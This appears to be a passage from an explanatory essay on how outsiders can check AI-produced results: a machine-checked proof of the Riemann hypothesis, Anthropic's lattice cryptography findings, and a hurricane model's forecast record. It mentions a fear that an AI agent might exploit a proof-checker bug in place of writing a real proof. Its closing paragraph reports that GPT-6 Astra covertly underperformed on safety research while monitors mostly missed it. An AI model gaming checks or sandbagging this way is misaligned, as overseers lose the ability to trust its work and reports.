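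Michael Rubinstein ran his own checks at the University of Waterloo and also finished on 21 November (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). He found that the proof depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out the possibility that it assumed what it was supposed to prove. Five days later he confirmed a second version that Alpöge's colleagues had cut to about 76,000 lines.

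Using several checkers guards against a bug in any one of them, much as a second laboratory guards against a false DNA match. This was a concern because AI models had recently become good at finding such bugs. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that some people feared an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing the requested proof, though he had not seen one do so unprompted.

Using several checkers doesn't help, however, if the logic they share is flawed. Breitner therefore built con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it can never accept a false theorem. That proof assumes that standard set theory is consistent, as most of mathematics does.

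People who accept the result still have to trust Mathlib's definitions. Those who can't run the checks also have to trust the people who did. Sutherland and Rubinstein both used Claude Code, a programming tool from the company whose AI had helped find the proof. That would have been a weakness if only one of them had reported a result. But they published their files or scripts, and anyone with about 100 gigabytes of memory could repeat the main checks, so a false report would have been easy to expose.

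Buzzard had been less able to check an earlier Anthropic project, a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. His own computer ran out of memory, so he could compile the code only after Anthropic gave him access to a larger one.

The checks also did not require anyone to understand why the Riemann hypothesis is true. Rubinstein has been writing a guide to the argument with the help of three AI systems. The draft of 22 November is 265 pages long and still relies on thirteen statements that it does not prove outright.

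### A panel's assessment of an attack on encryption

A proof about encryption may not settle whether anyone's data are at risk. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers with machine-checked proofs, all based on results about lattice cryptography that an internal Claude model had found. A lattice is a regular grid of points. In hundreds of dimensions, some questions about which points lie close together are extremely hard to answer, and cryptographers use that difficulty to protect data. They hope it will also protect data against quantum computers, which could break much of today's encryption. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has adopted two lattice systems, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, as standards.

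Both systems use lattices with extra algebraic structure, which makes them more efficient. The most prominent of Anthropic's papers describes a quantum algorithm that exploits this structure. With this algorithm, the work needed to break the lattices increases much more slowly than cryptographers had believed as the lattices grow in a certain way. Shortly before the papers came out, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* that if the result was correct, some of the main forms of post-quantum cryptography were "not really 'post-quantum' at all". He added that the algorithm was apparently too slow to use.

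Both remarks can be right, because an attack that scales well may still be impractical at the sizes people use. Suppose, with invented figures, that an old attack on a lattice of size n takes 2 to the power n/2 steps, and a new one takes 2 to the power 20 × (log₂ n)². The new attack takes far fewer steps at size 65,536 (2⁵¹²⁰ instead of 2³²⁷⁶⁸) but far more at size 256 (2¹²⁸⁰ instead of 2¹²⁸). ML-KEM and ML-DSA are built from pieces of size 256, and their stronger versions use more pieces instead of larger ones.

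Specialists had to work out how much computation the attack would really need. The Cryptography Incident Review Group lists 21 members, mostly academics, who serve in a personal capacity. Anthropic sent the results to several of them on 16 November, and the group published its view two weeks later, whereas the national breast implant panel had taken more than two years to report. The group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that attacking even the smallest versions of the two standards would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits. The group made this estimate with help from AI models, using assumptions that favoured the attacker.

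The claims in this case have different kinds of support:

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| The algorithm solves certain structured-lattice problems much faster as they grow | Machine-checked proof |
| It currently costs far more than older attacks on ML-KEM and ML-DSA | The panel's estimate |
| Someone will probably improve it in the near future | The panel's expectation |
| Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices | Anthropic's own report |

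Only the first is a theorem. Even there, Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) warns that a correct formal proof may not match every claim in the published papers. Buzzard found this problem in OpenAI's collection.

The harder Anthropic looked for a better attack, the more reassuring its failure to find one should be. If its search had a 50% chance of finding an existing weakness, finding nothing should halve the odds that there is one. With a 5% chance, the odds should hardly change. CIRG asked AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. Outsiders could then make this calculation themselves.

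The panel recommended continuing the move to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer resources. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, written for the security firm Trail of Bits, Ryan (2026) also found no practical attack. He thought people who rushed to replace their systems were more likely to cause a security failure by making a mistake. On 3 December, NIST (2026) reported that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

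These three opinions agree, but they are not fully independent, because everyone assessed the same papers. NIST was also judging its own standards, and its brief statement gave no technical details that others could check. The panel's statement is more useful to a non-expert because it gives a cost estimate and the main reasons for it, so another cryptographer could show that the estimate was wrong if it were.

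Outsiders had no such help with another set of discoveries announced the same week. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said they had separately found weaknesses, unrelated to the lattice papers, in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government, which urged a faster move to the new standards but didn't name the affected systems. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes how the public had to piece the story together from hints. One expert inferred from official guidance that a widely used family of codes was vulnerable, and another passed on what an unnamed source had told him.

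Both companies said they would finish replacing their own vulnerable systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. Moving so quickly is expensive, so this is better evidence than a warning alone that they believe what they told the government. But it doesn't let anyone else check whether they are right.

### The hurricane forecast record

Weather forecasts are easier to check because the outcome is known within days. A forecaster can measure the distance between the predicted and actual positions of a storm's centre, then average these errors over many forecasts. This is the kind of track record that Goldman thought might be a novice's best evidence, and it requires no knowledge of how the model works.

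Google DeepMind's hurricane model has done well by this measure. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026), hurricane specialist Michael Lowry compared it with the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts. In the 2026 season through 6 September, the model predicted storms' paths more accurately, with errors up to 30 percent smaller at five days. It predicted storms' strength about as well as the official forecasts did.

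AFP reports in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026) that the model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, and that the center ranks the model among its best tools. The center has used AI models since June 2025, so its official forecasts may already benefit from them. If so, the comparison understates how much forecasters gain from AI.

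Lowry's figures cover only part of one season, and a season contains fewer independent tests than forecasts. Forecasters issue many forecasts for each storm, and a model that has the winds steering the storm wrong will probably be wrong several times in a row. Twenty forecasts whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are worth only about two independent ones, by the formula Hossain and colleagues used for AI judges.

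An average can also hide rare but serious failures. Suppose one model misses by 140 miles every time, while another misses by 100 miles in 19 forecasts and by 900 in the twentieth. Both have an average error of 140 miles, but a city that relied on the second model might evacuate too late. Forecasters need to know how large the worst errors were and whether anything gave warning of them. Even with a long record, they have to assume that the next storm will resemble earlier ones.

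### When none of these checks is available

For much of the work people give to AI systems, there is no precise statement a computer can check, no independent expert with the time and access to assess it, and no early outcome to judge it by. A plan for keeping a future AI system under control may lack all three, since nobody can write "this plan will work" as a theorem, the details may be secret, and a flaw might not appear for years. Even a developer that can see everything its model does may miss poor work. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra did worse on some safety research without disclosing it, and that the company's monitors mostly failed to detect it (*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, November 2026).
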